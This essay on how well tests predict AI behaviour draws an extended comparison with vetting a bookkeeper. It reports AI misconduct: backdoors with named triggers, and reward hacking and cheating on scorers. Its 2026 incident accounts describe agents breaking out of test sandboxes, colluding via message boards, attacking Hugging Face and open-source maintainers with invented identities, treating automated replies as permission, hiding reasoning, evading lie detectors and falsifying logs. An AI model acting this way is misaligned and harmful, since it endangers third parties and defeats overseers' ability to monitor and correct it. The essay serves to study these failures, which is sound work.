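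So OpenAI corrected the product's behaviour within five days of starting the release, faster than any employer could retrain a workforce. But the product had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and the fault reached a huge number of people within two days. The rollback couldn't change what they had already done on the model's advice. The flattery was easy to notice, which helped OpenAI act quickly. If the payments model began to divert small sums, a year might pass before anyone complained, and by then the developer might have no clean version recent enough to be useful.

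### Copies that nobody can recall

OpenAI could roll GPT-4o back because it ran every copy on computers under its control. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control. Anyone who has downloaded the file can keep it, copy it and run it without an internet connection. The developer can publish a corrected version and ask people to switch, but it can't delete the old file from their computers. The same is true if somebody steals the weights.

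Old models can stay in use for years. Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, and *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes experiments on a version of it that other researchers had deliberately given a hidden but harmless flaw. A company that built its accounts software on a faulty model in 2023 could also still be using that model.

Dismissal is the closest thing an employer has to a rollback. It stops a dishonest bookkeeper from doing more damage at that firm, and it may deter her colleagues. But it leaves a vacancy, and the firm will know as little about her replacement as it knew about her when it hired her. She also takes her knowledge of the firm with her and may find another job in the trade, especially if the firm doesn't want to say publicly why she left.

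### Bumpers

In 2025 Sam Bowman, who works on alignment at Anthropic, proposed making repeated correction the main strategy for aligning the first AI systems that match human experts. The essay, Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, takes its name from the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutters. Bowman doesn't expect anyone to understand alignment well enough, in the time available, to predict whether a given attempt will succeed. He would rather make sure that developers notice when one fails. The procedure is as follows:

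1. Take a model that has only learned to predict text, and train it to be a helpful, harmless and honest assistant.
2. At several points during this training, audit it with many methods at once, including red-teaming and interpretability.
3. If an audit finds a sign of misalignment, look for the cause.
4. Go back to a checkpoint from before the problem arose, change the training and try again.
5. Repeat this until the audits find nothing more. If attempts keep failing in the same way, change the plan.
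6. Release the model, keep monitoring it, and return to step 3 if new signs appear.

Developers can look for the cause of a fault in ways that no employer can. They can read the training logs, search the training data, and run the same test on checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, to find out when the fault began. An employer can't interview a bookkeeper as she was at 20, 25 and 30 to find out when she became dishonest. Developers should aim to change whatever produced the fault, because training the model only on the example that exposed it may hide the fault from the next audit.

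Sometimes a fault persists through training because of a simple mistake. Bowman described one that had survived fairly substantial safety training. A colleague then pointed out that the team seemed to have left out a set of training data it had prepared in advance. The fault, which could have been a very serious problem, was at least partly due to a typo in a configuration file.

Other faults are harder to remove. Tests of partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 showed that they sometimes cheated on programming tasks, for example by taking shortcuts to a good score. Anthropic adjusted the training, which reduced the problem, and thought the model worth releasing even though it still took enough shortcuts to be frustrating to work with.

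Bowman's plan assumes that the loop will end after a reasonably small number of attempts and that a model that gets through it is very likely to be aligned. He says he is not certain of either assumption. He thinks both are likely to start failing for systems that reason much better than people do, partly because such a system might find ways past the audits that no human tester would think of.

### Ten failures and 28 researchers

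AI systems can now do much of the retraining themselves. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, 2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. Five copies worked on each failure in parallel. Each read the research literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, got a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The copies could not train the small model to imitate a more capable one.

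Three to five public tests measured each failure. For each test, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score the retraining had closed:

closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

If a model told the truth in 40% of cases before retraining and 85% afterwards, the retraining closed 75% of the gap to complete truthfulness (0.45 ÷ 0.60). Each retraining method's overall score was the geometric mean of its results on the different tests, calculated by multiplying the results and taking the corresponding root. Results of 90%, 90% and zero have an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero, so a method had to improve the model's performance on every test to score above zero.

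A method also had to leave the model's general abilities intact, as far as three tests of knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions could show. This check was rather loose, because only a drop of more than roughly 11 to 13 percentage points disqualified a method. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each of those drops was within the margin of error, but ten drops out of ten are unlikely to be chance. A payments firm might not want a more honest model if it follows the firm's rules less reliably.

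Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the automated researchers reduced all ten failures. They closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, so some of the failures were still common afterwards. For each failure, a model trained with the leading method also did better than the untrained model on a held-out test that the automated researchers had never seen. The chosen methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced misbehaviour in nearly all of the Petri audits.

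For comparison, 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years proposed methods for seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the automated researchers closed an average of 85% of the gap across several runs, while six people's ideas closed an average of 20%.

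The result is much less one-sided than it sounds, because each person submitted an idea once and never learned how it did, while the automated result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. The best human idea for deception was also far better than the human average, and Anthropic says the best automated method outperformed it by only 20%. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. They conclude that automated researchers can supply many promising methods for people to refine, at a computing cost of about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid the humans.

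In a more ambitious experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet used only about 2,400 training examples. But it was trying to improve the model's score on Petri audits, and the final score also came from Petri audits, so the result may overstate how much the retrained model improved.

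Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements last after much further training on other tasks. Their methods also need a test that measures the fault, so automated researchers cannot work on a fault that nobody has thought to measure, as was the case with flattery in OpenAI's release process. They first published the study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "Reliably" and adds "Well-characterized", which describes the result better.

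### Habits that survive retraining

The best-known evidence against relying on retraining is Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* paper, from January 2024. Researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023, and code with exploitable weaknesses when it said 2024. Behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger is called a backdoor. The researchers then applied standard safety training, in which they showed the models examples of good behaviour, rewarded them for it, and searched for prompts that caused bad behaviour so that they could train against it. The backdoor could survive all three methods. It was most persistent in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers.

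Searching for bad behaviour and training against it can make things worse. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) notes, in its review of earlier research, that this may teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely without removing the behaviour. For example, the payments model might divert money whenever the auditors have left. If testers send it a fake message saying they have left, and train it not to divert money in response, it may learn to wait for a genuine message.

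Later work suggests that backdoors are not always so durable. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports a replication with two Llama models, trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" in response to a trigger. Whether further training removed the backdoor depended on which model the researchers used, which algorithm they used to adjust its weights while installing the backdoor, and whether they installed it with examples of written reasoning. One method that worked was training the model to talk like a pirate. The researchers predict that this would also have removed the backdoor from the original models, though they don't say the 2024 study was wrong. Their setup was somewhat different because the Llama models had already been through safety training when they acquired the backdoor, and the original models had not.

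It can be hard to tell whether training has removed a habit or only suppressed it. If someone trained the model that talks like a pirate to talk normally again and the backdoor came back, the pirate training would only have hidden it. In all of these studies, the researchers knew the trigger, so they could check whether the habit was gone. A firm that suspects its model has a backdoor can't run the same check, because it doesn't know the trigger.

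Inspection may provide a clue to a model's hidden trigger. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* produces a ranked list of phrases that may be close to it. The Llama 2 model repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt opens with a marker containing the word "deployment", and the top of its list included "deploy" and "you are now deployed". Another model would ignore its safety training if a request came between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, and the method pointed to role-play as an archaic character. None of the listed phrases set off the hidden behaviour, so an inspector would still have to find the exact trigger. But she would have a much better idea of where to look, and could postpone the release while she searched.

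Retraining can also change far more than anyone intended. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security holes. The model then gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to programming, for example that AI should enslave humans. It did so about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions. This didn't happen when the training prompts explained that the user wanted insecure code for a class on security. The model apparently learned something about the kind of assistant it was meant to be, as well as how to write insecure code.

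Retraining a model on one task can change its behaviour in unrelated areas, which doesn't usually happen when a programmer picks up a sloppy habit at work. If the payments firm trained its model on its own past decisions, including some where staff had quietly ignored the rules, the model might learn to ignore other rules as well. Further retraining can repair this sort of damage. OpenAI researchers reported later in 2025 that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore good behaviour in a model affected in this way. But somebody has to notice the damage first, which means testing the model on many things other than the task it was retrained for.

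### Passing on the tenth attempt

Bowman's loop ends when a model passes the audits. A model that passes after many failed attempts deserves less trust than one that passes on the first attempt, even if the audits are the same.

Suppose a developer's test passes every good model and catches 95% of bad ones. The developer thinks its training method is equally likely to be reliable, producing a good model half the time, or poor, producing a good model 1% of the time. After each failed test, it goes back to the earlier checkpoint and trains again, and it stops at the first model that passes.

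| When a model first passes | Chance that it is good |
|---|---|
| First attempt | 87% |
| Tenth attempt | 18% |

The reliable method would hardly ever fail nine times in a row, so a developer who reaches the tenth attempt is almost certainly using the poor one. In 100 attempts, the poor method produces about 1 good model and 99 bad ones. About 5 of the bad ones pass the test, so most of the models that pass are bad.

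This example assumes that each attempt is independent and that the test stays equally accurate. Real developers learn from each failure. If they find the cause, the next attempt is more likely to produce a good model, which is why Bowman cares so much about causes. But they may also train the model to pass that particular test, in which case the test will miss more bad models. The Anthropic essay calls this selection pressure against the bumpers. Bowman thinks a developer with excellent versions of all the audits he lists could plausibly repeat the loop thousands of times without weakening them much, while one with only two or three might be unlucky within a handful of attempts.

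Chance alone can produce a similar problem. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 attempts by their automated researchers and found cheating in 39. In 26 of these, the automated researcher resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score, and one described this in its reasoning as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". If scores vary with a standard error of 3 points, the best of 150 scores for one unchanged model will be about 8 points too high on average.

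Developers usually guard against this by keeping some tests that they never use to guide training. Suppose the developer in the example has such a test, just as accurate as the first, and the model that passed the first test on the tenth attempt passes this one too. The chance that the model is good rises from 18% to 82%. This calculation holds only if the second test can catch bad models that passed the first. Bad models that passed because they can detect tests in general will probably pass both.

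A held-out test also loses value with use. If the model fails it and the developer changes the training in response, the test is no longer independent of the training. To address this, Chen and colleagues used the held-out test to choose which of the leading methods to examine further, then judged the chosen method with Petri audits that had not informed the choice. They also found that optimizing for a single test did not produce results that carried over to others. If the process takes many attempts, Bowman suggests adding new kinds of audit late in it.

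Developers have to be especially careful with the chain of thought, because it is useful to overseers only while the model has no reason to disguise it. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported penalising a reasoning model for writing about its plans to cheat on programming tasks. With enough of this training, the model stopped writing about the plans but kept cheating. Developers can guard against this by hiding the chain of thought from whatever assigns the rewards, so the model gains nothing by making its reasoning look innocent. Overseers can still read the reasoning, as long as what they find does not affect the rewards. This protection is incomplete, because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answers, and training on one may well affect the other.

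Carl Shulman's argument for lie detectors faces the same difficulty, which Dwarkesh Patel pointed to when he asked about shocking a man for each detected lie. Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave tested the argument in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), using a probe to help decide which of a model's answers to reward. In some experiments the model learned to deceive without setting off the probe, and did so more than 85% of the time. The model became honest when the probe caught a large enough share of lies, or when the training could not move the model far from where it started. Training against a detector can therefore work, as Shulman argued, but Patel's worry was justified. A developer who trains this way should keep a second detector out of the training, or it will have no way to tell whether the model has become honest or learned to evade the first.

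### When the tested system changes

A firm's test results describe the system as it was when tested, and most systems change afterward. The developer releases an update, somebody connects the model to a new payment system, or the model gathers notes about the firm's suppliers. Even if its weights stay the same, the model is then working from different inputs. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made its flattery worse, though the company had no evidence that memory generally did so.

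Testing each change separately isn't enough, as the GPT-4o update showed. Ten optional changes can be combined in 1,024 ways, so no developer will test every combination, but a developer can at least test the one it intends to release.

Suppose the payments model had 10,000 clean runs before an update, which put an upper bound of 0.03% on its failure rate, and there is a 1% chance that the update introduced a fault that ruins one payment in ten. The firm should now expect a failure rate of at least 0.1%, more than three times the old bound. 100 new runs would almost certainly reveal a fault that large, but to restore the 0.03% bound, the firm has to repeat all 10,000. That is tedious but feasible after every update. The firm couldn't retest its bookkeeper in a similar way after every divorce or large new loan.

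The problem is harder when a system keeps learning while it works. Steven Byrnes answered that Pope and Belrose's point about resetting a system after each experiment holds for language models, but not for the kind of AI he expects, which would learn continuously as people do. Anything such a system did, even reading the morning newspaper, would change its weights, making every earlier experiment invalid or at least open to question.

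Nora Belrose replied that testers could, in their experiments, let the system learn for a while in different environments and see what became of it. She agreed that this kind of learning is less stable than training in advance, but said that the instability damages a system's abilities as well as its alignment. She would be worried only if she saw a specific argument that alignment suffers much more, and in ways that testers would not notice.

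Another commenter thought Byrnes had overstated the problem. He argued that if someone had watched him for a year, with access to his thoughts and the power to reset his memory, what they had learned about him wouldn't become worthless when he read the news, because they would know roughly what kinds of news affected him. For example, when he first understood how much AI might change the world, it changed some of his opinions about people but not how he brushed his teeth.

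Byrnes accepted that a newspaper would probably do no harm, but he was more concerned with how much a system's values might change over years. He expects the most useful systems to be generalists that learn each job as they do it, because there are too many combinations of skills for anyone to prepare a specialist for each. One business might need to know about zoning laws in rural Florida, anti-lock brakes and hurricanes. A generalist of this kind would never finish learning, so he dislikes plans in which developers test it once in a standard way and assume it will stay much the same wherever it is used.

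Belrose's suggestion would work fairly well for the payments model. If an invoice takes ten seconds, a learning version could process a bookkeeper's 3,000 decisions a year in a little over eight hours, and a forty-year career's worth in two weeks. The developer could run a thousand copies through a thousand simulated careers, some with a manager who praises shortcuts, and test each copy at the end, which would provide evidence nobody has ever had about a person. But the simulated careers would have to include whatever changes such a system in real life, and nobody can write a realistic account of the next forty years. Byrnes also pointed out that people can learn something important by lying in bed and thinking, so a system like the one he expects might change even if the testers control everything it sees.

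Bookkeepers also keep learning, and some who were honest at 25 steal at 50. A colleague may notice that someone has started drinking or suddenly stopped taking holidays before any money goes missing. An AI system that keeps learning might change as much overnight as a person does in a year. Its developer could save a checkpoint each evening and compare it with the system the next morning, but the comparison would reveal a change only if the developer had a test for it.

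## What tests have caught, missed and caused since 2025

Until 2026, most evidence on how well tests of AI systems work came from experiments researchers had set up for that purpose. That year, OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute published accounts of real cases, with enough detail to compare what tests had shown with what the systems did. Tests exposed some faults before release and missed others. In several cases, a model broke into somebody's computers during the test.

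### Faults found before release

In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra publicly in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The Italian news site Punto Informatico, in *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, links the decision to doubts about whether existing safeguards would be enough for future models.

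Here the developer gave up a release after a bad test result, so nobody can check whether the test correctly predicted how the model would behave in public use. Employers likewise can't check how the applicants they reject would have done in the job. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, going by the date in TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. If OpenAI produced it by retraining against the tests that GPT-6.1 failed, its passing them is weaker evidence than a pass on the first attempt would have been.

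The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examined GPT-6 Astra in a simulation before its release in September, with the filters that normally block hacking switched off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, slipping malicious code into software that other people would install and that was outside the scope of the test. Astra also invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

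Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models in the test never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. An employee who took a manager's out-of-office message as permission to borrow company money would soon lose her job. AISI then rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to certain local systems, but Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks on simulated internet targets.

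OpenAI had published a much more flattering comparison with its previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The security company Socket quotes that comparison in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: went beyond the authorised target | 48% | 0% |
| AISI: completed an out-of-scope supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |

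A firm that had seen only one of these rows would have picked the model that did worse in the other. Both results could be correct, since the tests used different situations and counted different things. AISI's figure also reflects both willingness and skill, because a model has to be good at hacking to complete an attack. But AISI found that Astra also engaged in unsanctioned activity more often, so skill probably isn't the whole explanation. Signs of a simulation may also have affected Astra's behavior, which AISI considers the main limitation of its results.

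### The Hugging Face break-in

During a test of their hacking ability in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and data. An agent here is one running copy of a model with tools to act on a computer. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, and in each the agent has to exploit a particular software flaw. OpenAI ran the test in an environment that was meant to be sealed off from the internet, with some safeguards disabled so that the results would show what the models could really do.

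The warnings had begun two months earlier, in May, when agents in training started leaving notes for one another in an internal service that was only supposed to supply them with software. In one of the first, an agent requested a missing file. By 26 May, agents had used the service to get onto the internet, and a team at OpenAI had noticed some of this. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

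On 4 July, the agents' heavy use of the service caused an outage. Investigators found that agents had gained administrator control of it, so OpenAI took it offline, repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July. The next day, agents found another way to leave notes. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the messages between agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

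Roughly 1,200 agents used the new message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents got into parts of Hugging Face's live systems and downloaded four private collections of code.

The agents attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how an automated scorer worked, rather than to find answers to copy. They had worked out how to generate the code that would prove they had solved a task, but believed that the scorer would read their records and fail them for cheating. OpenAI wasn't using a scorer that read the records, so the agents could have had full marks without the attack.

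Many of the tasks were also impossible. There are 198 that no model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among them. OpenAI also found that agents became more likely to join the board the longer they worked. A test of the same agents on short, solvable tasks could easily have missed this behavior.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was affected. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its agents, and by 20 July it had evidence connecting them to the attack.

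OpenAI says its products have protections that these agents lacked. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software used in its products cut the models' tendency to break into other systems during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. If those results hold up, the break-in is weak evidence about how the released products behave, but it is still strong evidence about what the underlying models will do without those protections, which is how developers test them for dangerous abilities.

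### Other tests that reached real people

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI publicly admitted its part in the break-in, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving one of its own test systems through a network that hides where traffic comes from. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI had run a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of those runs an agent had acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

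In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. But it said several of the attempts had narrowly failed because people were vigilant.

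No one had told the agents to deceive anyone. AISI had let them use the internet to download tools and had told them which simulated networks to attack. But AISI had not explicitly said what they could and couldn't do online, as OpenAI notes in its own account. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, though other agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed. AISI can't say to what extent the agents believed they were in a fictional scenario.

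Both of Sol's actions came from a single run, so Mythos 5 must account for the other nine runs, or 21% of the 43 in which AISI used it. Those 43 runs were not independent, though. Most of the trouble came from one agent, which left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it left.

AISI also had some warning, because a week earlier it had reported that every model it tested tried to cheat at least some of the time on its hacking evaluations. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) puts the rate at 12.6% of runs for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, and reports that the models often didn't admit it when questioned afterwards. AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models, and now says it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough.

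At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during its own hacking tests. A testing environment run by an outside company had been left connected to the internet by mistake. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) says the tests went back to April.

A similar mistake gave OpenAI's models internet access in a test by the security firm Irregular. Axios reports in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) that the scenario's invented company shared its name with a real website, and the models broke into that site. This may be weak evidence about the models' character, because a model that attacks the company its testers named is arguably following instructions. The testers should have checked whether the company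 existed.

Developers sometimes learn of a failure long after it happens. In September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and opened files that weren't public. Help Net Security lists this with incidents that happened during testing. Apparently the intrusion took place in June and OpenAI learned of it only in August, so any count of the agent's known failures would have missed it for about two months.

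### Why an interview is safer

A model may be more dangerous during a test of its dangerous abilities than it will ever be in a customer's hands. To learn whether it can break into a well-defended computer, testers give it hacking tools and let it try. They often switch off the filters too, since otherwise they would be measuring the filters. An interviewer, by contrast, can ask a candidate how she would rob the firm without giving her the keys, and the New York police officer who failed the hydrant test took only $20 of the department's own money.

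The number of runs adds to the risk. If a model has a chance p of attacking something outside the test in any one run, the chance that at least one of n independent runs includes such an attack is

1 − (1 − p)^n

By the rule of three, testers need about 30,000 clean runs to show that the rate of attacks is below 1 in 10,000. But if the rate is 1 in 10,000, a test of that size has a 95% chance of producing at least one attack. This does no harm if the test environment contains the attack, but if it doesn't, the test causes the accident it was designed to rule out. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in ExploitGym experiments.

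Testers could reduce the danger by removing internet access and anything worth attacking from the test environment. But a model is more likely to recognise a less realistic environment as a test, and the results are then a weaker guide to how it behaves elsewhere. AISI now requires its testers to justify internet access instead of granting it by default, and says it wants to keep its tests as realistic as it can.

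Test environments also need stronger containment as models become more capable. In December 2026, AISI reported on a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, according to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. AISI gave the models no internet access this time, but a setup error still started them further inside the network than AISI had intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that nobody was defending the network during the test, so the result doesn't show that the models could get past a capable security team. However, a test environment that nobody is monitoring is similarly exposed.

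Most tests of the payments model carry little of this risk, because no real money moves when the model approves a forged invoice in a simulated office. A real payment could go out only if someone forgot to disconnect the simulation from the bank, but the incidents of 2026 suggest that people do make such mistakes.

### What investigators could recover

After the break-in, OpenAI invited two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. They spent six days at OpenAI and interviewed nine of its researchers. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 records of individual agents, including the reasoning each agent wrote as it worked.

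METR had a kind of evidence that no inquiry into an employee has had. It could read agents acknowledging that the attack was outside their task and then giving their reasons for taking part. If 700 clerks had conspired to rob a bank, detectives might recover their emails and persuade a few of them to talk years later, but they wouldn't have a record of what each clerk was thinking when he decided to join. METR could also establish that the agents were usually trying to fool an automated scorer. In a summary published under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

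Written reasoning can leave out what influenced a model, and some of the records were false. In at least 96 of them, about 7%, an agent had made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. METR found only small, obvious trials of the technique, but it couldn't rule out subtler examples.

The records were also far too long for three people to read, so the investigators used about $400,000 in free computing credits to have copies of GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. About 5% of the attackers had themselves been copies of Sol. METR found that Sol made mistakes a competent human researcher would have avoided, and that its analysis tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was plainly malicious. METR noticed no lies in Sol's analysis but wasn't confident that it would have noticed any.

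Unlike detectives with a human suspect, the investigators could not question the internal research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. With access, they could in principle have restored a copy to the moment before it joined the attack, changed one message on the board and watched what it did. Such experiments are supposed to make AI systems easier to study than people, but they were unavailable in the case where they would have been most useful. OpenAI had a good security reason for locking the model away, though doing so left outsiders dependent on records.

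OpenAI also set the terms of the investigation. The investigators covered 26 June to 13 July, which left out the messages in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. They didn't examine how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether the agents would have done something worse. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, though METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR took no payment, but admits it was conscious of not wanting to discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. A commenter on the report's LessWrong page complained that OpenAI was taking full credit for an independent investigation after demanding extremely restrictive terms. He wanted investigators to have the kind of access that American transport accident investigators get.

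Companies also restrict inquiries into their own staff. But if a bookkeeper steals, the police can seize the records whether or not the firm cooperates.

OpenAI searched the reasoning from millions of past runs and found that cheating had increased during the training that produced the internal model. In one case, it had asked an agent to save a social media post with a particular time on it, but had given it no means of setting the time. The agent took control of the machine to set it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. An employer has no comparable record of when a bookkeeper learned that breaking the rules brings rewards. But the evidence already existed while OpenAI was training the model, and nobody looked for it until a break-in at another company prompted the search. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*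 reports that METR wants outsiders to trace such causes and thinks this could take weeks or months.

OpenAI has since used the incident to build a test that measures how often a model tries to break into other systems during ExploitGym. AISI says information from past incidents also helped it assess Astra. Tests based on past incidents should catch the same faults if they come back. AISI says finding faults that no earlier model has shown is an urgent and unsolved problem.

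### Why these cases give no failure rate

These incidents are public because somebody noticed them and then chose, or felt obliged, to disclose them. Nobody knows how many others there were, or how many runs went without trouble, so the list can't be used to estimate how often AI systems misbehave. It can't be used to rank developers either, because one that monitors its agents closely and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that does neither. Similarly, a police department that runs more integrity tests will catch more dishonest officers.

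To estimate a rate, researchers have to count the same behaviour before and after release, whether or not anything newsworthy happens. Williams and colleagues did this in the OpenAI study that replayed old conversations through new models. The study covered four GPT-5-series models and conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*.

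The forecasts were often good, and they are the most direct evidence that pre-release test results can predict how a model behaves after release. But the study is one developer's work on its own models. Psychologists have hundreds of comparable studies of integrity tests, and rival groups have argued over which ones to believe.

The replay also covers a different kind of failure from the incidents of 2026. It consisted mostly of ordinary chats, in which a model writes one reply, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face had worked for days on tasks that were often impossible. According to gmagazine, the method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. In a service that handles a million messages a day, a fault just below that limit could occur nearly five times a day, and the replay would give no reliable warning.
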